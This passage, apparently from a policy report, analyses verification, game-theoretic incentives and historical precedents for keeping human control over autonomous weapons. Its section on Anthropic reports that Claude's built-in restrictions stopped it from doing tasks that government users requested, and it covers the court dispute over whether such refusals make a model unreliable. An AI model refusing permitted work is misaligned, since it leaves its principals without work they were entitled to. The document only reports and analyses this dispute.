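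A state could keep extra consoles and crews to show inspectors, then bypass them in war. Counting consoles and crews is also less useful for small drones, because their pilots need only a portable controller and a screen.

An inspector checking whether a weapon depends on its operator would want to know which frequencies it uses and what it does when the link fails. An enemy needs the same information to jam the link. If the inspector's government used it for jamming, the inspected state would have a stronger reason to let its weapons act without an operator.

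### Limits on what outsiders can see

Limits on the number, range or payload of drones reduce what a state could gain by removing human control, though they don't prove that a person is in control. In the repeated game, deterring a patient state requires a 7 per cent chance of detection when cheating gains it 2 points, and half that chance when the gain is halved. Inspectors can count large drones and estimate their range from their size and fuel without learning anything about their software.

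States could also ban weapons that search for targets but have no data link, since nobody can approve an attack by a drone that can't receive messages. The ban would have to exempt missiles sent to fixed coordinates, because a person has already chosen the target. But a link is weak evidence of human control, because the owner can install one and not use it.

All these limits leave room for cheating. A state could add larger batteries after an inspection or arm civilian drones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and how widely armed forces and industry used each one. Drones since 2006 fell into their "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look alike and both are widely used. So did cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and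 modern space technology. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

That pattern comes from five cases classified by the researchers who proposed the theory, but the mechanism is plausible. Inspectors need more access when violations are hard to recognise, and that access reveals more when the technology is widely used. Inspectors examining one type of drone may discover weak points in others. A visit to a civilian drone factory may show how many military drones a country could build in wartime.

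Verifying that a human controls a weapon is even harder than telling a military drone from a civilian one, because the permitted weapon and the forbidden one may be identical.

### Checking the software

In *software attestation*, a secure chip hashes the program a device is running and signs the hash. An inspector can compare it with the hash of an approved version, possibly remotely. This would detect an unauthorised update that doesn't change the weapon's appearance.

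A matching hash shows only that the program is the approved one, so someone must first establish that the approved program can't choose targets by itself. A drone that can follow a marked truck through jamming already contains much of the software it needs to find an unmarked one, and the difference may be a setting or an order to the unit. The owner could also add a second computer after the inspection to imitate the operator's approval. Engineers keep retraining recognition software to deal with new camouflage, so inspectors would have to approve each new version.

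A narrower check might be more practical. Gubrud and Altmann suggest weapons that work only with physical keys held by the operator and commander. Inspectors could examine the component that accepts the keys and releases the weapon, without seeing the targeting code. They would still have to make sure that nobody could bypass the component. On a drone that explodes on impact, the component would have to control the fuse.

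### Watching tests and training

Gubrud and Altmann are more hopeful about detecting preparations. They argue that powerful autonomous weapons will need extensive testing under autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide. Satellites and radio intercepts might reveal hundreds of drones manoeuvring together with little traffic to their operators. Each side can look for this with its own intelligence services, without access to its rival's bases. Inviting observers to exercises would provide better evidence but reveal more about tactics.

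To avoid detection, a state could test in small groups, rely on simulation, or train its software on combat footage. It could also claim to be testing a permitted system. From a distance, the hands-off attacks in the Ukrainian defence ministry's trial would look the same as attacks in which the drone picked the vehicle itself. Watching tests is therefore more likely to reveal a large swarm than a new mode on a drone that attacks trucks.

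### Enough openness, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states sign so few arms control agreements, because a state can let its rival see as much as the rival needs. In their model, if inspections did nothing except reveal cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would notice cheating at once and could respond as well as if there had been no deal.

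But inspections also show the rival where a state is weak. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that a deal works only if inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal works. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

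In the repeated game, deterring a patient state (δ = 0.9) from cheating requires inspections with at least a 7 per cent chance of detecting it, while an impatient state (δ = 0.6) requires 44 per cent. Suppose that a rival could learn how to defeat the inspected state's drones from any inspections with more than a 30 per cent chance of detection. The patient state could then accept any level between 7 and 30 per cent, but no level would deter the impatient state without exposing its drones.

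States can probably allow only a little inspection of their targeting software without endangering their security. According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off between transparency and security is worst when a weapon is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets. They cite cyber weapons as much harder to limit than warships, and targeting software resembles cyber weapons in most of these respects. An inspector searching it for a hidden mode might also learn which objects it recognises, how certain it must be before it attacks, and which decoys could fool it. Every copy shares those weaknesses, so one leak could make thousands of drones less effective. Sealed hashes reveal far less, but they can't show that an autonomous mode exists until someone uses it.

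These secrets lose value as engineers retrain the software. A government that would never show an outsider last week's attack records might agree to show last year's. The delay would give cheaters more time before they are caught, though that matters less if they are patient.

Political unwillingness can be a bigger obstacle to arms control than verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Weapons are unlikely to have become that much harder to inspect within a few years, so politics probably explains much of the drop.

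### Inspecting at random

Inspectors can't be everywhere, and a state that knows where they will go next can hide its violations. An *inspection game* models this problem. In the example below, an inspector decides whether to visit a base while the inspected state decides whether to comply. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists the inspector's first.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
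| **Inspector visits** | −1, 0 | −1, −6 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the inspector always visits, the state complies, and the visits become a waste. If the inspector never visits, the state cheats. In equilibrium, both choose at random. The inspector visits with probability x such that cheating earns the state nothing on average:

2(1 − x) − 6x = 0

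This gives x = 1/4. The state cheats with probability 1/5, because the inspector then loses 1 point on average whether it visits or stays away.

Harsher punishment doesn't reduce cheating in this game. If the penalty for getting caught rises from 6 to 18, the inspector visits only 10 per cent of the time, and the state still cheats 20 per cent of the time. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating, which falls to 10 per cent if a visit costs half as much.

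A treaty could do better by fixing the number of visits but keeping their timing and location secret. If the inspector must visit 26 per cent of the time, the state no longer gains by cheating and should always comply. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 point to 0.26.

All this assumes that a visit always reveals cheating. If an inspector notices a forbidden software change only half the time, visits must take place more than half the time to deter cheating. If the inspector notices it less than a quarter of the time, even constant visits aren't enough.

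Random sampling can also limit how many secrets a state reveals. Gubrud and Altmann would open attack records only when there is evidence of a violation, but inspectors could also check a few at random. If 2 per cent of a state's approvals were fake, a random sample of 50 would include at least one fake about 64 per cent of the time. The state would have to reveal 50 attacks instead of thousands, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the fake.

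### Verification that stops being fast enough

Inspections that work when an agreement begins may later become too slow. Gan models this problem for a pause in AI development, during which inspectors would count chips and audit data centres while computing power kept growing.

After a year of compliance, the country that is behind needs 8.6 months of cheating to catch up, down from 12 at the start. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a secret programme is therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later. Deterring cheating requires a monthly chance of discovery of about 3 per cent at the start and 6.5 per cent after two years.

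When monitoring starts to take too many resources depends heavily on how fast computing power grows and how similar the countries are. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, that point would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin given the resources monitoring is assumed to take. Gan counts only those resources. If inspectors also learned military secrets, an agreement could become unacceptable sooner.

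These methods and dates don't transfer directly to weapons. Training the largest AI models takes data centres full of chips, which inspectors can find and count. But a targeting program can run on a module small enough to fit in a drone, and developers can train it with far less computing power. Data-centre inspections would therefore miss most such programs, though they might catch a very large project, such as training software to command a huge drone swarm.

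The general problem applies to weapons, because the time to respond can shrink while both arsenals look unchanged. Suppose two states keep equal numbers of drones and require human approval for every attack. At first, removing that requirement might take six months of new hardware and testing, so an inspection every three months could catch it. A few years later, with better processors already on board, it might take one overnight software update, and the same inspections would come too late.

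Gan also considers two countries with equal capabilities. In that case, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, and if being ahead is enough to win, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Two armies with autonomous modes installed but switched off are in a similar position. Their restraint depends less on inspectors than on whether the army attacked first could survive long enough to activate its own autonomous mode.

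## Which commitments would change the payoffs?

Inspectors can catch a state that secretly drops human approval, but a promise is easier to keep if breaking it gains nothing. A measure can remove the incentive to break it by lowering the speed gain g or the speed loss l, or by raising the state's own cost c. The table starts from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with c = 2 and e = 1, and shows the effect of lowering g and l. All the payoffs are invented.

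| Outcome for one state | g = 4, l = 5 | g = 1, l = 5 | g = 1.5, l = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It automates alone | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both automate | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| The rival automates alone | −5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Restraint is dominant |

Cutting g to 1 makes the game a stag hunt, in which each state restrains itself only if it trusts the other enough to do the same. Cutting g only to 1.5 makes restraint dominant if l also falls to 2.5. A state left behind then gets −2.5, which is better than the −3 it would get by automating too, so neither state has to trust the other.

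Raising c makes automation less attractive whether or not the rival automates. If g and l stay at 4 and 5 but c rises to 4.5 for both states, automating alone yields −0.5 and mutual automation −5.5, so restraint is again dominant. If c rises for only one state, its rival still automates, and the state with the higher c gets −5 instead of −3. A government that passes a strict law on its own may therefore worsen its position.

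### Defences on one side or both

A state's defences lower its own l and its rival's g, because an interceptor that protects a base also reduces what an attacker can gain. Both states have to build defences to reach the last column of the table.

If only one state pays for defences, it has g = 4 and l = 2.5, while its rival has g = 1.5 and l = 5. No pair of fixed choices is then an equilibrium. The protected state automates if its rival restrains, and the rival responds by automating too. The protected state then prefers to restrain, the rival does the same, and the cycle starts again. In the mixed equilibrium, the protected state averages −2 and its rival −1. Both do better than the −3 of mutual automation, but the rival gains more, even though it didn't pay for the defences.

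Governments also tend to buy defensive and offensive systems together. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Senate's 2027 defence spending bill has $35.6 billion for air and missile defence and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force, and adds $3 billion to develop and buy drones. The administration has separately asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The defensive systems reduce what a rival could gain by attacking, but the extra drones may increase what it fears losing.

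### Why a good deal can fail

Defences take years to build, so governments may have to rely on promises in the meantime. A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails even though both sides prefer it, because one side would later gain by breaking it and can't credibly promise not to. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this can lead to war when power shifts quickly.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute land worth 100 in total, 10 of it this year and 90 over all later years. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today. By next year B will have a drone swarm, and A's chance will fall to 20 per cent. The winner keeps the land, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

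If A attacks now, it can expect 60 and B can expect 20. A deal that gave A 65 and B 35 would be better for both. But even if B handed over all of this year's 10, A would still need to receive 55 of the remaining 90 later. By then B could expect 62 from a war, so it would leave A at most 28. A can therefore count on no more than 38 from a deal, so it attacks now to get 60.

A slower shift would make a deal possible. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, B could expect 35 from a war next year. A could then get as much as 65 from a peaceful settlement and would have no reason to attack.

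Powell found the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. A state that lets its rival strike first suffers a large and sudden loss of power, much like A's. Leventoğlu and Slantchev objected in 2007 that the theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the problem unless one side is completely destroyed. The objection applies especially to drones, because a raid on drone factories might delay a swarm by only a few months.

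A promise to keep human approval has the same weakness. A state with poor targeting software may sincerely accept a limit today and want to escape it once the software improves.

### Tying hands and paying to signal

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make its intentions believable. It *ties its hands* by arranging to lose something if it breaks its word. It incurs a *sunk cost* by giving something up now, whatever it does later.

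In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 3 for automating cuts the payoff from automating alone from 2 to −1, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. A sunk cost of 3 lowers every payoff equally, so the state still prefers automating alone (−1) to mutual restraint (−3).

A sunk cost might still reassure a rival, but only if an aggressive state would refuse to bear it. Suppose the rival will restrain if reassured and automate otherwise. A peaceful state with g = 1 gains 3 by reassuring it, because its payoff rises from −3 to 0. An aggressive state with g = 4 gains 5, because it can then automate alone and raise its payoff from −3 to 2. The aggressive state would therefore accept a larger sunk cost than the peaceful one, so bearing the cost doesn't show that a state is peaceful.

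Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reached a similar result for a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They ask how the United States could keep adversaries from attacking first by convincing them that it wouldn't use such power to destroy their independence. In their basic model too, tying hands works because a large enough penalty gives even an aggressive state a reason to keep its promise, not because it reveals the state's intentions.

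Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. A penalty that looks large to a state today may look trivial once that state is much more powerful, and a government's aims may change. The first difficulty is smaller for drones, since few of today's weapons are decisive, but the second is just as serious.

### Mechanisms for a powerful state

Automatic penalties are among the mechanisms that transfer best to weapons. Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party reported serious violations, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. European governments used the procedure in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the result. Similar sanctions for weapons violations would add to c, but they would add less if major trading partners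 refused to apply them. Harsher penalties would also give rivals more to gain from faking evidence of a violation.

With *escrow*, a state hands assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. For a state about to dominate the world, the deposit might have to be impossibly large. In the drone example, a deposit worth just over 2 points is enough. But if the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the state can wait until then and automate its weapons afterwards. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in another country, where their owner could use them remotely but the host could seize them. A defence ministry would be reluctant to do this with chips that its weapons depended on.

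An *active shield* is a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. It would let a state automate its defence without threatening anyone, but its software would have to recognise aggression. The owner might fake an attack to enable the weapon, or an enemy might hide a real attack from it. Patell and Guest think *geofencing*, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, would be easier because the weapon only has to determine its location. Jamming makes even that difficult for a drone that relies on satellite navigation. Limiting a weapon's range is cruder, but a rival can check it more easily.

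They also suggest that the Pentagon could update Directive 3000.09 as a public sign of restraint. The directive applies directly to autonomous weapons, but they warn that rivals might take an update as a hint that the United States had discovered something new. Their proposal to give Congress more say over first strikes would also need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" lasting more than a week. An attack by uncrewed weapons could be over in an hour and arguably involve no service members.

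### Pledges that lapse

A state can promise to keep human approval unless its rival drops it. The table compares this conditional pledge with an unconditional one in the original prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty of 3.

| Outcome for one state | No pledge | Unconditional pledge | Pledge that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It automates alone | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both automate | −3 | −6 | −3 |
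| The rival automates alone | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Restraint is the dominant strategy if both states make the unconditional pledge. If both make the pledge that lapses, they are in a stag hunt and still need to trust each other. But the lapsing pledge is safer to offer first, because a rival that makes no pledge will automate, and the state that pledged then gets −3 instead of the −5 it would get under the unconditional pledge.

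It is hard to decide when a rival has broken its side of the pledge. A government could release itself by claiming without support that competitors show little regard for human oversight, as President Trump's June memorandum did. The pledge therefore has to specify what counts as evidence and who judges it. A notice period would give the accused state time to explain a stray attack, but a state that waits six months to respond to real cheating is at a speed disadvantage the whole time.

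### Narrow bans

A narrow ban has the best chance where g is already close to c. Weapons that select individual people as targets may be such a case, because software has more trouble recognising a soldier trying to surrender than a tank. If c is high for that reason, states would give up little by accepting a ban. But g may also be high in a long infantry war, and an army short of pilots might not want to give up drones that hunt soldiers. The ban would also be easy to evade, since a drone that attacks trucks without a human operator kills the people inside them.

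Automated nuclear launch is an easier case because, even without a treaty, restraint is probably the dominant strategy for a state whose missiles can survive a first strike. A ban could still reassure rivals, who may not know how that state's command system works. But a state with a few vulnerable missiles would give up much more by accepting a ban.

The United States and China may have made a broader agreement. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Frudd, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A nuclear launch would clearly count as major, but a drone attack on a truck probably wouldn't. Bessent also said that the United States must stay ahead in AI and that the agreement had nothing to do with that competition. As he described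 it, the agreement set no penalty for violations.

### Rules for incidents

A *confidence-building measure* is a step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes states less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons. It leaves g, l and c unchanged but can keep an accident from ending an agreement. In the repeated game with permanent retaliation, restraint had a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 periods when the chance of a false alarm was 5 per cent per period. If better communication cut the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent, restraint's chance of surviving would rise to 82 per cent.

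In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under the 1972 agreement, crews had to stay well clear of each other and not aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships, and each side had to give notice of dangerous activities at sea. The agreement didn't limit either navy's ships or weapons.

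A version for autonomous craft could set minimum distances and require a signal that nobody is steering. It could also make the owner responsible for every shot, whether or not a person approved it, so that a state couldn't attack deliberately and then blame the software. A drone programmed to keep a minimum distance may do so more reliably than a nervous captain. But a rival that knows the rule can exploit it, for instance by crowding a patrol drone that always gives way.

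Such an agreement could largely enforce itself in peacetime, because neither side wants a collision. It would suit the game of Chicken over a disputed strait, where it could make encounters less dangerous even if it persuaded neither state to keep human approval. In wartime the two sides want to shoot at each other, so most of the rules would no longer apply.

*Circuit breakers* would act after something has gone wrong. According to Rodriguez's summary of their interview, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic but considers circuit breakers vital.

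Two sides at war can't easily agree to a halt, but each can limit its own weapons. A state could program a group of drones to stop after three attacks in a minute until an officer renewed their authority. If a shared software fault would otherwise cause ten wrongful attacks at once, the limit would prevent seven. An enemy could try to trigger the limit with decoys before launching a real attack, so the limit would suit a border patrol better than a ship's missile defences.

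Circuit breakers reduce the joint cost e, which can make automation more tempting. With g = 1.5 and l = 2.5, restraint is dominant if e = 1. If circuit breakers cut e to 0, mutual automation brings −2 instead of −3, and a state that expects its rival to automate will do the same. Each state then needs to be at least 50 per cent sure that the other will show restraint before doing so itself. The breakers may still be worth having, because they limit the damage if both states automate.

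### Human judgment in American law

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. A president could then no longer undo those rules by ordering a rewrite of the directive, because only Congress can repeal a law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spell out some of what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central database would record failures and near misses.

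The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned.

The draft doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A supervisor on the loop could satisfy most of these rules. Their effect on c is also uncertain. Testing makes an autonomous weapon slower and more expensive to field, but it also reduces accidents, which could make automation more attractive in the long run. The rules may also be hard to enforce, because the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's testing office by two-thirds. If a ministry is instead held liable and has to compensate the victims of every wrongful attack, c rises with the number of mistakes.

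The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive to address many of the same issues, but leaves more to the department's discretion. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. Negotiations on a final bill continued into December, so the human-judgment provisions were still a proposal. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on chip exports to the bill. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Since the Senate draft is largely based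 on a Democratic bill, its supporters could try again next year if negotiators drop it.

### When a supplier refuses

A company that sells AI to an army can also limit its use, through contracts or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. In January 2026 Hegseth required AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic kept its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

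In response to Anthropic's doubts about reliability, the Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the Pentagon was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic had openly announced, and didn't accuse the company of secretly compromising Claude.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in a case about the government's broader restrictions, under a law that defines a supply-chain risk mainly as sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a law that covers anyone able to disrupt a system. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory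 Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably worried that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He noted that the model's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

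Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company. They said the Pentagon announced its decision before completing the required review, and that the ruling will discourage companies from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The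 September decision was then still the latest appeals ruling. It settled whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic but left open whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

One company's refusal can't bind a state that has other suppliers. The Pentagon had also given AI contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose the next-best product lowers g from 4 to 3.5. Automating alone still brings a net gain of 1.5, so the state automates with a different supplier. The refusal would change the state's choice only if the replacement lowered g to 2 or less.

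A joint refusal would have more effect, but each company would be tempted to take the contract the others had turned down. If each of the four companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be 24 per cent. The government could also build its own systems, and the administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. A drone doesn't need a model like Claude to recognise trucks, so a refusal by Anthropic would probably affect planning and analysis more than onboard targeting.

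A supplier's limits can still gain time and expose faults that a ministry would rather ignore. They offer a foreign rival little reassurance, because the government can change suppliers without telling anyone. A law would cover much more than one company's contract. If Congress banned automated nuclear launch, such a launch would no longer be a "lawful use", whichever company supplied the software.

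## What do earlier arms-control agreements show?

States have sometimes kept limits on weapons even during a world war, and at other times dropped them within weeks. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared dozens of attempts, from the medieval popes' ban on crossbows to modern treaties, and concluded that states want a limit when a weapon seems horrible compared with its military usefulness. To work, the limit also needs a clear line that forces can keep to in practice and a way for each side to check whether others comply. It helps if few states have to agree.

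In the model, a weapon's usefulness determines g and l, and the horror it provokes is part of c. The six cases below differ in how useful the weapon was, how visible cheating was, and how it was punished.

| Case | Military value | Was cheating visible? | What punished it? | What happened under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas (1899, 1925) | Low against troops with masks | Yes | Gas attacks in return | Collapsed in 1915, mostly held in 1939–45 |
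| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1907, 1930, 1936) | High | Yes, though each side blamed the other | Reprisals, and American entry into the war in 1917 | Collapsed in both world wars |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Doubtful | Rarely | Almost nothing | The Soviet Union cheated in peacetime |
| US–Soviet missile treaties (1972–91) | High | Mostly | The other side could build more | No war between the two tested them |
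| Blinding lasers (1995) | Modest, because dazzling is still legal | Probably, from injuries | Stigma | No army had fielded them by 2022 |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | High on a long land border | Mostly | Stigma | Five members left in 2025–26 |

Scharre and Lamberth drew their factors partly from these same cases, so a good overall fit is only weak evidence for the factors. Contrasts between similar cases are more informative, as are events since they wrote.

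### Gas, bombing and submarines

States broke a ban on poison gas in the First World War and largely kept to one in the Second. In April 1915 Germany released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters at Ypres, and argued that the 1899 ban covered only gas fired in projectiles. Britain retaliated with gas a few months later. Germany had both motives in the model, gain and fear. It hoped to break the stalemate, and it feared that France would use gas first, perhaps because American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell.

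By 1939 armies knew that gas did little to troops with masks. It had killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 per cent of the dead. The major powers also each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, so any of them that used it could expect the same in return. Several had accepted the 1925 ban only on condition that it lapsed if an enemy broke it, much like the conditional pledge to keep human approval. Restraint failed where the enemy could not retaliate in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had none. Britain also planned to use gas if Germany invaded, as the repeated game predicts for a government that might not survive the year.

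Low value and the threat of retaliation don't fully explain this restraint, because Britain and Germany also feared attacks on their cities and at first tried to avoid bombing each other's. But on 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and neither side held back after that.

Scharre and Lamberth, following Schelling, think gas and bombing differed in how clear a line each side had to respect. "No gas" was unambiguous. The rule on bombing allowed attacks on factories and docks inside cities, but aircraft could barely hit them, so accidents looked like deliberate violations. Gas also stayed in depots under central control, while bombers were already flying every night. Drones that patrol with an automatic mode available resemble the bombers much more than the gas.

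The submarine rules failed even though a sunken ship was hard to hide. They required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost the stealth that protected it, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. German submarines mostly complied at first. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile, so a submarine commander who obeyed the rules risked being shot at or rammed.

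Punishment did have some effect. Germany sank the *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. Repeated protests from Washington then brought a lull in such attacks. But in January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare, and by April the United States had joined the war against it. Governments nevertheless put the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rule, but Germany started making exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

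A rule that requires human approval of drone attacks has a similar weakness. An enemy can make the rule harder to follow by jamming the link to the operator, just as Britain made surfacing more dangerous for submarines. The parallel is strongest for drones that search for targets far behind the front. It hardly applies to a strike on a refinery, where getting approval puts the attacker at almost no disadvantage.

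### Lasers, mines and a secret biological programme

States first tried to regulate mines and then to ban them. A 1980 protocol let armies use mines if they kept the mines away from civilians, for example by marking and fencing minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines, and states have since removed or destroyed over 53 million.

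The clearer line probably helped, but so did the membership. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, so the ban mainly bound governments that thought they could do without mines. The ban is also less simple than it sounds, because its definition leaves out anti-vehicle mines, including those fitted with devices that can kill a person who tampers with them.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is narrower, covering only lasers designed to blind people permanently. It permits "dazzlers", which blind them for a short time, so an army gives up little by complying. Scharre and Lamberth think bans on new weapons last longer when they refer to a weapon's purpose rather than to technical details that may change. They cite the 1899 gas ban, which referred to projectiles, as an example of a ban tied to such details. Armies have complied with the laser ban even though it has no inspectors, but it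 isn't clear how much pressure the ban has faced, since few armies may have wanted the weapon.

Biological weapons show that a ban can fail even when the weapons have low value and the line is clear. The 1972 convention bans them completely, but it has no inspection system. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was building a huge secret weapons programme while it was joining the convention, and the programme continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe them.

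Other major powers didn't restart their own programmes in response. For a state that sees little use in a weapon, giving it up can be the best choice even if a rival cheats. But a treaty can't rely on every government making the same judgment in secret.

### Missile treaties and the third state

The missile treaties limited weapons that both superpowers valued highly, and they had lengthy rules. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the treaties' success to the need for only two parties to agree, and to rules that applied in peacetime. Missiles were also large enough to be counted. Early agreements relied on each side's own monitoring, including by satellite, and later ones added inspectors. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, although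 weaker earlier systems had failed badly. This finding does not rule out undetected failures.

Good verification didn't make the treaties permanent. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran, which weren't parties to it. In 2014 it accused Russia of violating the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Detecting the violation didn't bring Russia back into compliance, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and American strategists had come to share that concern. A third state's weapons make restraint between the other two less valuable.

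New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its initial term was ten years, and it allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Keeping the limits after that required a new agreement, whereas in most treaties the limits continue unless a party withdraws. The treaty was already weak before it expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though it said it would still respect the numerical limits. The expiry is therefore better evidence of how badly relations had broken down than of a sudden increase in what either side could gain by building more missiles.

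### Leaving the mine ban

The withdrawals from the mine ban are a better test of Scharre and Lamberth's factors, because they came after the 2022 study. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving, saying that military threats to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions".

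Finland also left, effective 10 January 2026, according to the Russian outlet Govorit Moskva, citing a Politico report. Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February (Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026)).

The ministers complained about Russia, which had never joined, and not about cheating by another member, so better inspections would not have kept these states in. They had accepted one-sided restraint while an invasion seemed unlikely, and the war in Ukraine raised their estimate of l. In the earlier example with unequal costs, a state keeps human approval at l = 5 and drops it at l = 8, although its rival behaves the same way in both cases.

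Mines began to seem more useful to states that feared a Russian attack, though they were no less horrible. Global Rift cites a Landmine Monitor count of at least 6,929 casualties from mines and leftover explosives in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Not every state bordering Russia left the mine-ban treaty, however. Norway chose in 2025 to stay.

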